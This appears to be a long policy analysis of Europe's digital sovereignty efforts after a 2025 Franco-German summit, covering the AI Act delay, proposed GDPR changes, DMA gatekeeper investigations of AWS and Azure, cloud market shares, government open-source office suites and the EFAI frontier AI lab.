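The two requests concern different groups of companies. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, apply to almost anyone who sells AI or handles personal data in Europe, including a start-up with three employees. The DMA applied to seven companies at the time of the summit, none with a European parent. On this reasoning, both changes would help European challengers, because lighter general rules would save them money and a stricter DMA would give them a better chance of winning customers from those seven companies.

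The argument is coherent, but it depends on who gets the relief, because rules that are simpler for everyone also help Google and Microsoft. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending simpler documentation from small and medium-sized companies to firms with fewer than 750 employees, but the main relief, the delay, applied to companies of all sizes.

Blankertz wrote that speakers in Berlin repeated "First innovate, then regulate" at every opportunity, and that the DMA was the only regulation they praised. Europe has in effect tried this approach with the cloud. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and the Commission opened its first gatekeeper investigation into a cloud service in November 2025. Over those nineteen years, banks and ministries built their systems around a few American providers, so regulators now have to reduce a dependence that earlier regulation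 might have prevented. France and Germany showed that they did not want to wait that long with AI when they asked the Commission to examine it under the DMA, a request that is hard to reconcile with the slogan.

The critics who put rights first believe that the AI and data rules exist to protect people, and that a benefit to start-ups is therefore not enough reason to relax them.

### The AI Act delay

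The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall into two groups with different starting dates. The first covers uses listed in the act, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers of such software must check the training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can overrule the result. The second covers AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

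France and Germany supported a 12-month delay. The amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 gave companies at least that long. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates.

| High-risk duties | Original start | Start after a 12-month delay | Start under the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
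| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The first group therefore got 16 months and the second 12. The summit probably had little to do with the extra four months. The Commission included both dates in the proposal it presented the next morning. Under that proposal, the duties would begin once technical standards were ready, or on those dates at the latest. The French and German governments may have influenced the proposal earlier in the autumn.

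The best argument for the delay is that the standards were late. European standards bodies were supposed to spell out what the act's general requirements mean in practice, such as how to test a hiring program for bias. Without a standard, each developer has to interpret the requirements on its own and hope that the authorities agree. This is a good reason to wait for the standards, but it does not support the broader claim that innovation has to come before regulation.

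The delay makes it harder for an applicant whom a faulty program rejects in the autumn of 2026 to prove discrimination. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but the applicant would not have the records the AI Act would have required. The amendment took effect only six days before the first duties would have started, so companies that had prepared nothing gained an advantage over those that had prepared for the original date. Some companies will now expect another delay in 2027.

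heise online described the request as a delay of high-risk rules for large language models, which makes it sound broader than it was. The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. A bank that uses one of Mistral's models to assess loan applicants got more time, but Mistral still has to publish a summary of the data it trained the model on.

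The amendment also added a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

### Data protection

The proposed changes to data protection have moved more slowly. The Commission split the Digital Omnibus into two proposals, one for the AI Act and one for data protection, cookies, cybersecurity reports and other data rules. The AI Act proposal had to pass before August 2026 for the delay to work, while the other had no such deadline.

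Merz told journalists in Berlin that he wanted to prioritise data security over data protection, and called this a good offer to citizens and companies. Data security keeps thieves out of a database, while data protection also limits what the database's owner may do with it. An insurer could securely encrypt its customers' medical histories and still use them to raise premiums, so better security does not replace the rule that Merz wanted to relax.

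According to Blankertz, the aim was to convert the GDPR to a "risk-based approach". The most disputed change in the Commission's proposal was to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient files with codes, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends the files to an AI start-up. If the start-up cannot realistically identify the patients, the files would not count as personal data in its hands, and the GDPR would not apply to what it does with them. The EU's highest court had partly adopted this view in a September 2025 ruling. The Commission also wanted to clarify that companies may often train AI on personal data without consent, and to require them to report data breaches to the authorities only when the risk to people is high.

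The first change would help the start-up, which could work with medical data without hiring a specialist lawyer. It would help advertising companies too, because the profiles they trade also carry a code instead of a name. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

On 17 July 2026 the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) said that the talks on the remaining packages, especially the digital one, needed "more ambition". The two governments set up a high-level working group to conclude the negotiations quickly, and said that they wanted to maintain "relevant standards and policy goals". They did not say which standards were relevant, although choosing them is the hard part. In November Leisegang attacked the German government's wish to loosen data protection, still describing it as a plan. A year after the summit, this request had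 therefore led to a good deal of negotiation but, it seems, no law.

### How a cloud service becomes a gatekeeper

The Commission opened three investigations on the day of the summit. Two are into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers, and the third is into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

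A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by size.

1. It offers one of ten kinds of service that the law lists, among them search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing.
2. It has annual sales of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three member states.
3. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, three years in a row.
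4. The company reports these figures to the Commission, which designates it unless the company can show that its case is exceptional.
5. If the figures fall short, the Commission can investigate and designate the company anyway. It has to find that the company has a significant impact on the EU's market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable.

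Amazon and Microsoft are worth far more than €75 billion, so the user count is the likely obstacle. For cloud services, the DMA counts only end users who use the provider's own service in return for payment. If a bank with five million customers runs its app on Amazon's machines, those customers are not counted because they are using the bank's service.

*Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a paper from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Merz's party, calls this the "platform-pipeline mismatch". The DMA was designed for platforms, which connect two groups, as an app store connects developers and phone owners. A cloud provider is more like a pipeline that supplies one customer, who then uses what it supplies for something else.

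The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) calls it unusual to designate a service that doesn't meet the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission has done so once before, in April 2024, with Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to qualify automatically. But the iPad was close to the threshold and is a platform in the ordinary sense, so the cloud cases stretch the law further.

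### What the Commission found

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that it intended to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives its reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for many years. They seem to have invested far more than their competitors, and their customers face high costs if they leave. The Commission also answered part of the Franco-German request on AI, finding that a provider's AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

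The evidence for an entrenched position is strong, but the evidence for a "gateway" is weaker. Google's search engine is a gateway because a shop that disappears from it loses customers who would have found the shop there. If the bank moved its app from Amazon to OVHcloud, its customers would not notice. Amazon's power lies in making the move expensive for the bank. If the companies challenge a designation in court, the Commission will have to persuade judges that this kind of power makes a service a gateway. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its own designation and lost in 2024.

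Amazon and Microsoft objected at once. Amazon's cloud division argued that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment. This is partly right, since the Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for switching from 12 January 2027. But all three large American providers had already begun to waive their fees for moving a departing customer's data, and those fees are usually the smaller part of the cost of switching. If a company would have to spend €25,000 on transferring its files and €2 million on rewriting programs that work only with Amazon's database, free transfer will not persuade it to switch.

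Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud service and its AI model Gemini, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the omission matters for sovereignty because customers who find it easier to leave Amazon may go to Google, which would have fewer duties than its two larger rivals. The DMA can therefore make the cloud market more open without bringing European providers new customers.

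*Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, welcomed the preliminary decision. The institute's European director, Max von Thun, said the two companies had used their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors" and overcharge businesses and governments.

### What designation would change

If designated as gatekeepers, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. They could then no longer favour their own products, and would have to make their services work with rival ones and let customers move their data elsewhere (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

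Some of these duties are easy to apply to the cloud. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* proposes applying the DMA's ban on tying to the large providers' login systems. A Lyon firm selling accounting software on Azure could then let its customers log in through a European service, and Microsoft could not require its own. The DMA also forbids a gatekeeper to use the data its business customers generate on its service to compete with them. Amazon, for example, could not study how a start-up's product performs on its servers and then build a copy.

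Other duties in the DMA fit cloud services badly, because lawmakers wrote them for search results and app stores. The ban on ranking one's own products first does little in a market where customers negotiate contracts over several months. Cloud customers complain more about software licences. Microsoft has charged more for running some of its software on certain rivals' clouds than on Azure, which the DMA does not clearly forbid. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition.

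The third investigation may therefore matter more than the other two. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the investigation looks at barriers between services, restricted access to data, the bundling of products and one-sided contract terms. If the Commission finds gaps, it can adapt some of the DMA's duties to the cloud through a delegated act, without a new law. It gave itself about 18 months, until roughly May 2027. *The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026), a paper published by IE University in Spain, notes that the Commission's general review of the DMA in April 2026 found that the law was working overall but singled out cloud computing for further attention.

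The Commission had aimed to finish the two gatekeeper cases within twelve months, by about 18 November 2026. On 2 October Bloomberg reported that it had drafted a designation for November and that the date might slip, as Stan recounts. The date did slip, but at the end of the month the Commission still wanted to impose the extra duties, according to Dobler (2026) in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen*. On 6 December Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed it.

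A delay of a few weeks does not mean the EU is retreating from enforcement, because in June heise online's *EU to soon classify AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under DSA* had already given the end of 2026 as the expected date. If the decision comes in December, the gatekeeper duties will apply from about June 2027, some nineteen months after the summit.

### The digital tax

France and Germany did not agree on a digital tax in Berlin, and it does not appear among the eight commitments they announced.

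France has a 3 per cent tax on what large companies earn there from targeted advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. Three weeks before the summit, the French National Assembly voted to double the rate. Lescure had warned the deputies that a disproportionate tax would bring disproportionate retaliation from the United States. A few days after the summit, the Assembly rejected the whole revenue part of the budget bill, including the increase.

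Wolfram Weimer, Germany's federal commissioner for culture and media, had suggested a rate of 10 per cent in May 2025, but Merz's government had not even decided whether to impose a tax or a levy. The choice mattered because revenue from a tax would go into the general budget, whereas a special levy in German law has to serve a particular purpose, such as supporting the media.

A European tax would have been harder still. The Commission's 2018 proposal failed because Ireland and the Nordic countries objected, and tax laws need the consent of every member state. The Commission can designate Amazon under the DMA without Ireland's consent, which is one reason why France and Germany could go further together on competition than on tax. The summit did not bring the two governments any closer to a joint tax.

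For digital sovereignty this may not be a great loss. The French tax does not apply to what companies pay for cloud services, so it does not reduce the dependence that most worried the summit's participants. Europeans also bear some of the cost. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3 per cent within months of the tax's introduction in 2019. A tax can raise money for European projects, which the Franco-German list lacked, but it does not give a ministry a new supplier or make it easier to leave its current one.

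### Do rules hold European companies back?

Merz and Macron both assumed that European companies would grow faster with fewer rules. Some evidence supports this, and the best of it concerns the GDPR.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The European companies cut their data storage by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent relative to the Americans, as if data had become about 20 per cent more expensive. The reduction in storage is not necessarily all a loss to society, because some of it may be data that companies should never have kept.

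*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites' use of outside services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop the small suppliers, and Google's share rose. Merz could fairly cite this as a case where a rule meant to restrain large companies hurt their smaller rivals, but relaxing the rule now would not necessarily bring the small suppliers back.

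The evidence is much weaker for the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect when the summit met, so they cannot have caused Europe's lag in AI. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors, but that effect is hard to separate from other deterrents.

Europe's digital rules explain its weakness in cloud computing less well than its weakness in other digital markets. European providers' share of the cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft won that market while serving the same customers under the same European law. The three companies did have some advantage from first growing large at home under lighter rules, because they could afford European lawyers by the time they needed them. But Japan, Canada and Australia, which have no AI Act, also depend on them.

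A lack of capital better explains Europe's weakness in cloud computing, given the cost of data centres. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), put the EU's share of the venture capital raised worldwide at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. Draghi also blamed regulation, noting that more than 60 per cent of EU companies see it as an obstacle to investment. Such a survey does not measure how much companies would otherwise have invested, and a manager who answers "regulation" may well mean 27 different sets of company, tax and labour law, which neither half of the Digital Omnibus touches.

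Rules affect market size because national laws divide the European market, while a start-up in Texas can sell to 340 million people from the start. The remedy is to replace the many national rules with a common one, which is nearly the opposite of having fewer European rules. The GDPR was meant to do this for data protection, where each member state had its own law before 2018.

France and Germany seem to have recognised at least part of this. In July 2026 they called for the EU to adopt the "28th regime", the single set of company rules that start-ups had asked for, by the end of the year. They also wanted an agreement on more integrated capital markets by then, and confirmed a Franco-German network to finance growing companies. These plans address the causes with the strongest evidence, at least for cloud services. They are also harder to carry out than a delay, because national governments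 would have to give up powers over company law and financial supervision that they have defended for decades.

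## Whether Europe has become less dependent since the summit

Common company rules and deeper capital markets will take years, but the dependence that the Berlin summit dealt with already existed in 2025. Europe depends on foreign technology in two senses. It buys most of its digital services abroad, and a foreign order or cut-off could do it serious harm.

A customer's spending on American suppliers and its vulnerability to losing their services can change independently. A hospital that keeps its files with Amazon and a tested copy with OVHcloud still pays Amazon as much as before, but it would recover much sooner if Amazon had to stop serving it. A firm that replaces an American accounting program with a German one spends more in Europe, but it is just as vulnerable to an American cutoff if the German program runs only on Microsoft's Azure.

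### What Europe buys abroad

The best data on purchases over time cover the cloud. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) compares providers' revenues in Europe. European companies more than tripled their sales between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell by about half. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2 per cent of the market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70 per cent.

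In a market of that size, European providers need about €600 million of extra sales a year to gain one percentage point of market share. If 100,000 officials each moved €200 of annual spending to a European cloud, that share would rise by about 0.03 points. Government offices switching to European providers would therefore barely change market share, at least in the first few years.

The figures date from July 2025, four months before the summit, so they are a baseline. The Commission was still using these percentages in June 2026 to justify CADA. Worldwide, the three American companies were still gaining market share when the summit met. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* put their share at 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 62 per cent a year earlier and 61 per cent the year before that. Their share is higher in Europe than worldwide partly because the world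 figure includes China, where local companies dominate.

Revenue figures also don't show which companies supply a provider. A French ministry that moves from Azure to Bleu pays a French company, which passes part of the fee on to Microsoft.

Data on public spending on American software are much poorer. Jarzombek's nine-figure sum for Microsoft licences covers only the German government, and the consultancy Asteres's €264 billion figure concerns sales between businesses. Tender records do not fill the gap, because public bodies often buy Microsoft licences through European resellers, which are then listed as the contract winners. Lower spending would also be weak evidence of reduced dependence. If Microsoft gave a ministry a 20 per cent discount to keep it as a customer, the ministry would spend less but be just as dependent.

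The research group Epoch AI estimated in spring 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in known large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else, including Europe. The split is approximate because Epoch AI used public information and covered only a minority of the world's clusters.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Main weakness |
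|---|---|---|---|
| European providers' share of Europe's cloud market | About 15% | 2022 to 2024 | Counts resold American software as European |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's share of the same market | 70% | July 2025 | Says nothing about how easily customers could leave |
| German federal spending on Microsoft licences | A nine-figure sum | November 2025 | One country and one supplier |
| Share of AI computing outside the United States and China | About 10% | Spring 2025 | Known clusters only |

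None of these figures covers the period after the summit, but purchases from American companies are very unlikely to have fallen much within a year, because few customers can switch providers that fast. On the summit's first anniversary, the European Parliamentary Research Service still described the EU as short of computing capacity and dependent on foreign providers. It treated the two problems as linked, since cloud and AI services run on computing capacity.

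The EU wants to expand that capacity with up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The plan amounted to €30 billion in July, of which about €1 billion was committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to three projects could each receive as much as €200 million from the EU in a first phase and €800 million in a second. Those three alone could therefore receive up to €3 billion, three times the committed sum. The call closed on 12 November 2026, and the EU expected to choose the winners by early 2027.

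The gigafactories will use American chips, as Stan points out, so they would increase what Europe buys abroad, at least while it builds them. They could still make Europe safer, because a chip installed by a European operator keeps working after an export ban, while a rented service can stop the same day. A ban would hurt later, when the operator needed spare parts or newer chips.

### How badly a cut-off could hurt

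Until the summer of 2026, Europeans who warned of a cut-off usually cited a single email account, Karim Khan's. In June the United States suspended access to the latest models of Anthropic, an American AI developer. A week later, French and German ministers at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, presented sovereignty as the answer (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

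The suspension was temporary. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026) lists the suspension, the dispute over Greenland and the throttling of the satellite service Starlink for Ukraine as reasons why Germany should have pursued sovereignty harder. The dispute over Greenland was a political threat, whereas the suspension and the throttling affected services that people were using.

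The suspension of the models is the most useful case for judging Europe's exposure, because it affected a commercial service. Companies that spend the same amount on AI can differ greatly in their exposure. A company that used Anthropic's model to draft letters could switch to OpenAI's within hours, while one that had built its customer service around the model would have had to test every answer again before switching. Neither would have been safe if Washington had suspended all American models at once.

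Bitkom's survey gives only a rough idea of that difference, because managers had to guess how long their companies could survive without digital imports. A good measure would show at least which services an organisation cannot do without, how long it would take to replace each one, and how much the interruption would cost. No official European statistic covers this.

France and Germany have promised to work on part of the problem. On 17 June 2026, the day they published their joint paper, Wildberger and Le Hénanff launched a forum of companies, researchers and officials (BMDS, *Franco-German Forum for the Future*, 2026). The two digital ministries coordinate it. The forum's legal basis is the 2019 Treaty of Aachen, and the governments decided in August 2025 to redirect the forum towards digital policy.

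The forum's first two tasks are to produce a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for buyers of digital products and to develop a "compatible methodology" for measuring the economic impact of digital dependencies on businesses. "Compatible" presumably means that French and German results could be compared. The forum planned a first event on the method for 18 June, with the European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty.

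The ministry did not explain its method. "Economic impact" could mean what companies lose while the service is running, for example when a supplier raises licence fees because its customers cannot leave, or what they would lose if the service stopped.

Suppose a machine builder rents its production planning software from an American provider for €500,000 a year. If the service stopped, the firm would lose €300,000 a day for the 20 days it needed to replace it, a total of €6 million. If the firm then pays a European provider €50,000 a year for a tested backup that can take over in two days, the possible loss falls to €600,000, although the firm still buys just as much from the American provider. A method that recorded only licence fees would show the firm as slightly worse off.

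The forum would do well to measure both every year. Its mandate covers businesses, so the two governments would also need to do something similar for their own ministries, tax offices and hospitals. They could use the six dimensions in their joint paper as a guide.

### Office software in the ministries

Merz's three-year deadline for sovereign digital workplaces in the German federal administration ends around November 2028. Merz said the plan came from the government's modernisation agenda, so it was not a result of the summit. He argued that the state needs to be able to keep working in a crisis, heise online reported. That reason concerns the state's exposure to disruption rather than its purchases. The government could test this exposure by disconnecting a ministry from its American suppliers for a day and seeing which work stopped.

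openDesk is the most likely alternative to Microsoft's office programs. It combines existing open-source programs, including Nextcloud for storing files, Collabora for editing documents and Open-Xchange for email. ZenDiS makes sure they work together and pays for improvements. A ministry can run the whole suite in its own data centre, so no American company can close its accounts.

The French state built much of La Suite numérique itself. The suite includes the messaging app Tchap, the video-call program Visio and the text editor Docs, which French and German developers worked on together. The two governments share code and standards where they can, but have kept separate suites. This makes it easier for each to satisfy its own officials, but it also means fewer users share the cost of each suite.

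France has the clearer user numbers. About 300,000 people a month used Tchap in 2025. Visio had about 40,000 regular users in January 2026, and the government planned to extend it to 200,000 and to replace Teams and Zoom throughout the state by 2027. The French state employs roughly 2.5 million people, many of them teachers and police officers. Visio reached less than 2 per cent of state employees, and the planned extension would reach about 8 per cent.

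Chat and video call programs are also the easiest to replace, because a ministry can start using new ones without converting any old files. Replacing a spreadsheet program is much harder when the ministry's files contain twenty years of formulas.

German use is more scattered. Outside the Chancellery, tens of thousands of teachers in Baden-Württemberg work with a version of openDesk, and the IT company of the German armed forces signed a seven-year framework contract with ZenDiS in 2025. That contract lets the armed forces order the software but does not show how many soldiers use it. A few departments of the Chancellery are a very small start for a federal government that employs about half a million people, including soldiers.

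The state of Schleswig-Holstein, which uses several of the same programs, is better evidence of whether a whole administration can switch. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft. By December nearly 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to the open-source office program LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off investment of €9 million. Most of the remaining workplaces used specialised programs that work only with Word or Excel. Some officials, including judges, complained about faults during the email move.

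These results suggest that three years is realistic for most federal desks if the government starts early, but too short for the specialised programs. They also cast some doubt on Merz and Macron's claim that sovereignty costs more. Schleswig-Holstein expected to recover its investment within a year, although the estimate leaves out the time staff spent learning new programs.

A switch can also fail for political reasons. Munich moved about 15,000 city computers to the open-source system Linux, but in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows. The federal plan has the same weakness, because its deadline is autumn 2028 and the next regular federal election is due in early 2029. If the work slips by six months, a different government may decide whether to finish it. The German government has already dropped its plan to buy AI from Mistral.

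### The European frontier AI laboratory

In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced the European Frontier AI initiative, a plan for a non-profit laboratory to work on the most capable AI models. The Brussels think tank CFG described it as "the world's best funded non-profit AI initiative" and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG supported the plan but thought carrying it out would be the difficult part, and asked for a clear mission, technically competent leadership and an effective way to share resources.

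*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that 30 leading researchers supported the initiative by January and that the launch was due in late March. The laboratory did not launch in March, and nearly four months later the French and German governments were still working on its legal form. On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council said that the next step was to structure the "entities" that would carry the initiative, and that a third member state should join before the end of the summer.

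On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). This is almost certainly the earlier frontier AI lab initiative under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission backed both, and both plans were for a non-profit laboratory. The research topics match too. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* had named world models as an early priority for the first project, and EFAI's plans also include them. World models are AI systems that learn to predict how their physical surroundings will change, which robots need to plan their movements.

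The governments were at least eight months late but brought in five more members instead of the one they had predicted in July. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, with more than €1 billion of initial funding.

Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, and the states are contributing computing time (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). The remaining €200 million or more could be public money or the value of that computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from another outlet's report, puts the computing time at 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. At €2 an hour, one year's computing time would be worth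 €200 million.

If that figure is right, the laboratory will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, about half the number in JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich in western Germany. In 2024 the American developer xAI put 100,000 chips into its first data centre in Memphis. Those chips could supply EFAI's yearly computing allowance in about six weeks.

EFAI has too little computing power to catch up with the American companies by copying them. Its plan to look for new types of AI model is more sensible, because researchers can test an idea on a small model before anyone spends a fortune on a large one. The governments also want the research to be open, which would let American and Chinese developers use the results on their much larger machines. Europe would keep the researchers and their experience, and perhaps some start-ups, but it would not necessarily have the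 best model.

Germany is also running its own competition, a €125 million challenge to build laboratories that could compete with American and Chinese ones within a decade. SPRIND (2026), the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams on 17 July. Each can receive up to €26.5 million without giving up shares. The budget covers that maximum for only four teams, so most will have to drop out or accept less. Four of the ten come from Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Including them fits the German idea of sovereignty with trusted partners better than the French idea.

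### European models and the fallback

In late 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the American ones. Mistral is behind both groups, so a company looking for an alternative to OpenAI can get a better model than Mistral's by downloading a Chinese one for free.

A German ministry can run a downloaded model, even a Chinese one, on its own machines, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. Chinese models tend to give their government's line on subjects such as Taiwan, outsiders cannot easily rule out hidden faults, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. But a ministry that lost its American model could still switch to a Chinese or French one, provided it had tested the replacement and rented or bought the machines beforehand.

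The French and Dutch governments presented further plans at a conference in Paris on 2 and 3 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that eight companies, among them Airbus, BMW, Siemens and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, agreed to work together on AI. Mistral and ASML want to develop computing capacity. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to large chip design centres. Of these projects, the design centres are the most relevant to Europe's dependence on Nvidia, but they would not give Europe factories to make the chips, and the most advanced AI chips are made mainly in Taiwan.

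The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035, a little under 1 per cent of the EU's economy. That figure rests on favourable assumptions. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, or roughly €100 million per project. The Commission was also working on a fund to invest in European technology companies.

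At the same conference, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe must now focus its investments "where the risks of dependency are the greatest". This is a better rule than Merz's "where achievable", but the Commission would need to measure exposure to know where those risks are.

### The American investment that Germany welcomed

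Germany meanwhile invited American technology companies to build more in the country. A week before the Berlin summit, Google had promised to invest €5.5 billion there up to 2029, including in a new data centre in Dietzenbach, near Frankfurt.

The sums announced at the Invest in Germany summit in October 2026 were larger. Amazon announced €16 billion for 2027 alone, and Nvidia promised €1 billion for German start-ups. The federal government agreed to a €300 million cooperation with Nvidia. On stage, Merz asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how Germany should regulate AI.

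Markus Beckedahl and Joris Kanowski of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie wrote that day that sovereignty was "off the table". They argued that nothing had happened since November 2025, "or the opposite", and that the American companies would invest only on their own terms. In his own post, Beckedahl called Amazon's promise a sham package because the company had spent nearly as much in Germany in each of the past few years.

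If he is right about the spending, Amazon would have built most of this anyway, and the government can claim little credit for it. The €16 billion is also a poor measure of Amazon's investment in the cloud, because the company runs a large retail business in Germany and some of the money may go into warehouses.

By October, France and Germany had defined sovereignty and founded the commons consortium with their partners, and work on the frontier laboratory was under way. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that nothing had happened, but most of these steps were preparations. If dependence is measured by how much a German company buys abroad, or by what it would lose if foreign suppliers cut it off, Beckedahl and Kanowski were closer to the truth than the government was in its speeches.

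The government can make a reasonable case for the investment. In July it had declared with France that both countries wanted to keep working with the leading AI nations and remain attractive to investors in digital technology. German companies need more computing power now than European providers can supply. Data centres in Germany bring construction work and tax revenue, and manufacturers can use them to train AI on their own production data. Many firms would otherwise rent the same American services from a data centre in Ireland or Virginia and be no more independent.

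Beckedahl and Kanowski accepted part of this. They wrote that little currently works without Nvidia and that nobody was asking Germany to do without the company's chips. They wanted the government to support alternatives and enforce existing law at the same time.

The three companies' investments affect Germany's exposure differently. Google and Amazon will own and operate their data centres, which adds computing capacity without changing who provides the service. This solves the first of the two problems that Parliament's researchers described, but not the second. Both companies would still have to obey an American order, and German police could occupy a data centre but not run its software.

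Nvidia mostly sells chips for others to run, and once a chip is in a German operator's data centre, it is out of Washington's reach. Nvidia's €1 billion investment in start-ups is a bigger concern. As Blankertz argued in 2025, a start-up with Nvidia as a shareholder has less reason to try a rival's chips. Beckedahl expected the money to draw the start-ups into Nvidia's ecosystem.

The purpose of the €300 million is disputed. Beckedahl called it a gift for graphics cards, but in the longer article he wrote with Kanowski the same day, they said the details were not yet known. They cited a report by the German news programme Tagesschau that the money might subsidise companies renting computing power from an AI cloud run by Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom. The government said the cooperation was connected with Plattform Industrie 4.0, its network for digital manufacturing, and would let companies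 train industrial AI with their own data.

If Tagesschau is right, some of the money would go to a German operator. It would still be more than twice the budget of SPRIND's competition for new European laboratories, and most of it could be spent on American chips.

The government could subsidise only companies that keep the models they train, store copies outside the AI cloud and show that another operator can run them. Nvidia would sell as many chips as before, but a car-parts maker that trained a model to find faulty brake discs could go on using it if Nvidia or Telekom ended the service.
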